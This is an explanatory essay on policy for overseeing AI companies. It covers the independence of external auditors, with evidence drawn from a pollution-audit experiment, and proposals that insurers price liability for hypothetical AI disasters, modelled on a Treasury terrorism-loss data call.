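Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline follows from voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. An auditor can counter the influence of funding and client demands because it can examine evidence that a company would rather leave out of its own report, but how well it does so depends on who chooses and pays it.

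The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangements were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut their pollution.

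Smoke is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model, and a repeat measurement can expose a false reading within days. Auditors of AI companies will have more room for judgement, so a wish to please the client can influence their findings more. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes the same objection to letting developers choose their auditors.

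The timetable is also a problem, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Without a standard, an auditor can describe what a company does but cannot easily fail it. If the companies agreed, the government could fix much of this without a new law by having them pay into a common fund and assigning the auditors itself. This would cause some delay, and the auditors would know less about the companies they audit.

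### Asking insurers to price a disaster

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it judged the risk badly. One argument for this is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. An insurer that has to pay might make the company more careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds cases in which insurers have reduced harm and others in which they have failed to.

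Cyber insurance, the closest precedent, is discouraging. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that insurers mostly failed to make their customers safer from hackers, and it expects AI risks to be even harder to price. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had not built the means to verify what their customers were doing.

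Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors have a more modest idea that needs no insurance market for AI. In Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, they propose that the US government require insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares insurers' losses from a very large attack. The Treasury has run an annual "data call" since 2016, and all but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part since 2017.

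The Treasury's 2026 scenario describes one attack in detail. Terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software at about the same time. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and the longest time the cloud service could be down. Each insurer works out what it would owe, and how much would be covered by its deductible, its share of losses above the deductible, and the government. A third party combines the answers and removes the names. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion.

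The proposal would protect estimates from client demands because the people answering would have no AI product to sell and could not refuse to answer. It would also be cheap. Carpenter and colleagues put the terrorism programme's spending at $4 million to $7 million a year. More than 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

But the insurers estimate only the loss if the attack happens, not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but the data call does not ask about plausibility, so whoever writes the scenarios would have to judge it. The insurers also stake no money on their answers, unlike when they sell a policy. The exercise suits power cuts and cyberattacks best, since human extinction would produce no insurance claims. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that one AI disaster might set off others, so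 losses could far exceed those of a single terrorist attack.

A good estimate of losses would still help an official who has no trustworthy probability. The $10 billion licensing scheme was worth its price if the yearly risk of a $10 trillion disaster was above 1%. If insurers showed that the disaster would cost closer to $2 trillion, the yearly risk would have to be above 5%. The official would still have to judge whether it was, but that is easier than estimating the probability.
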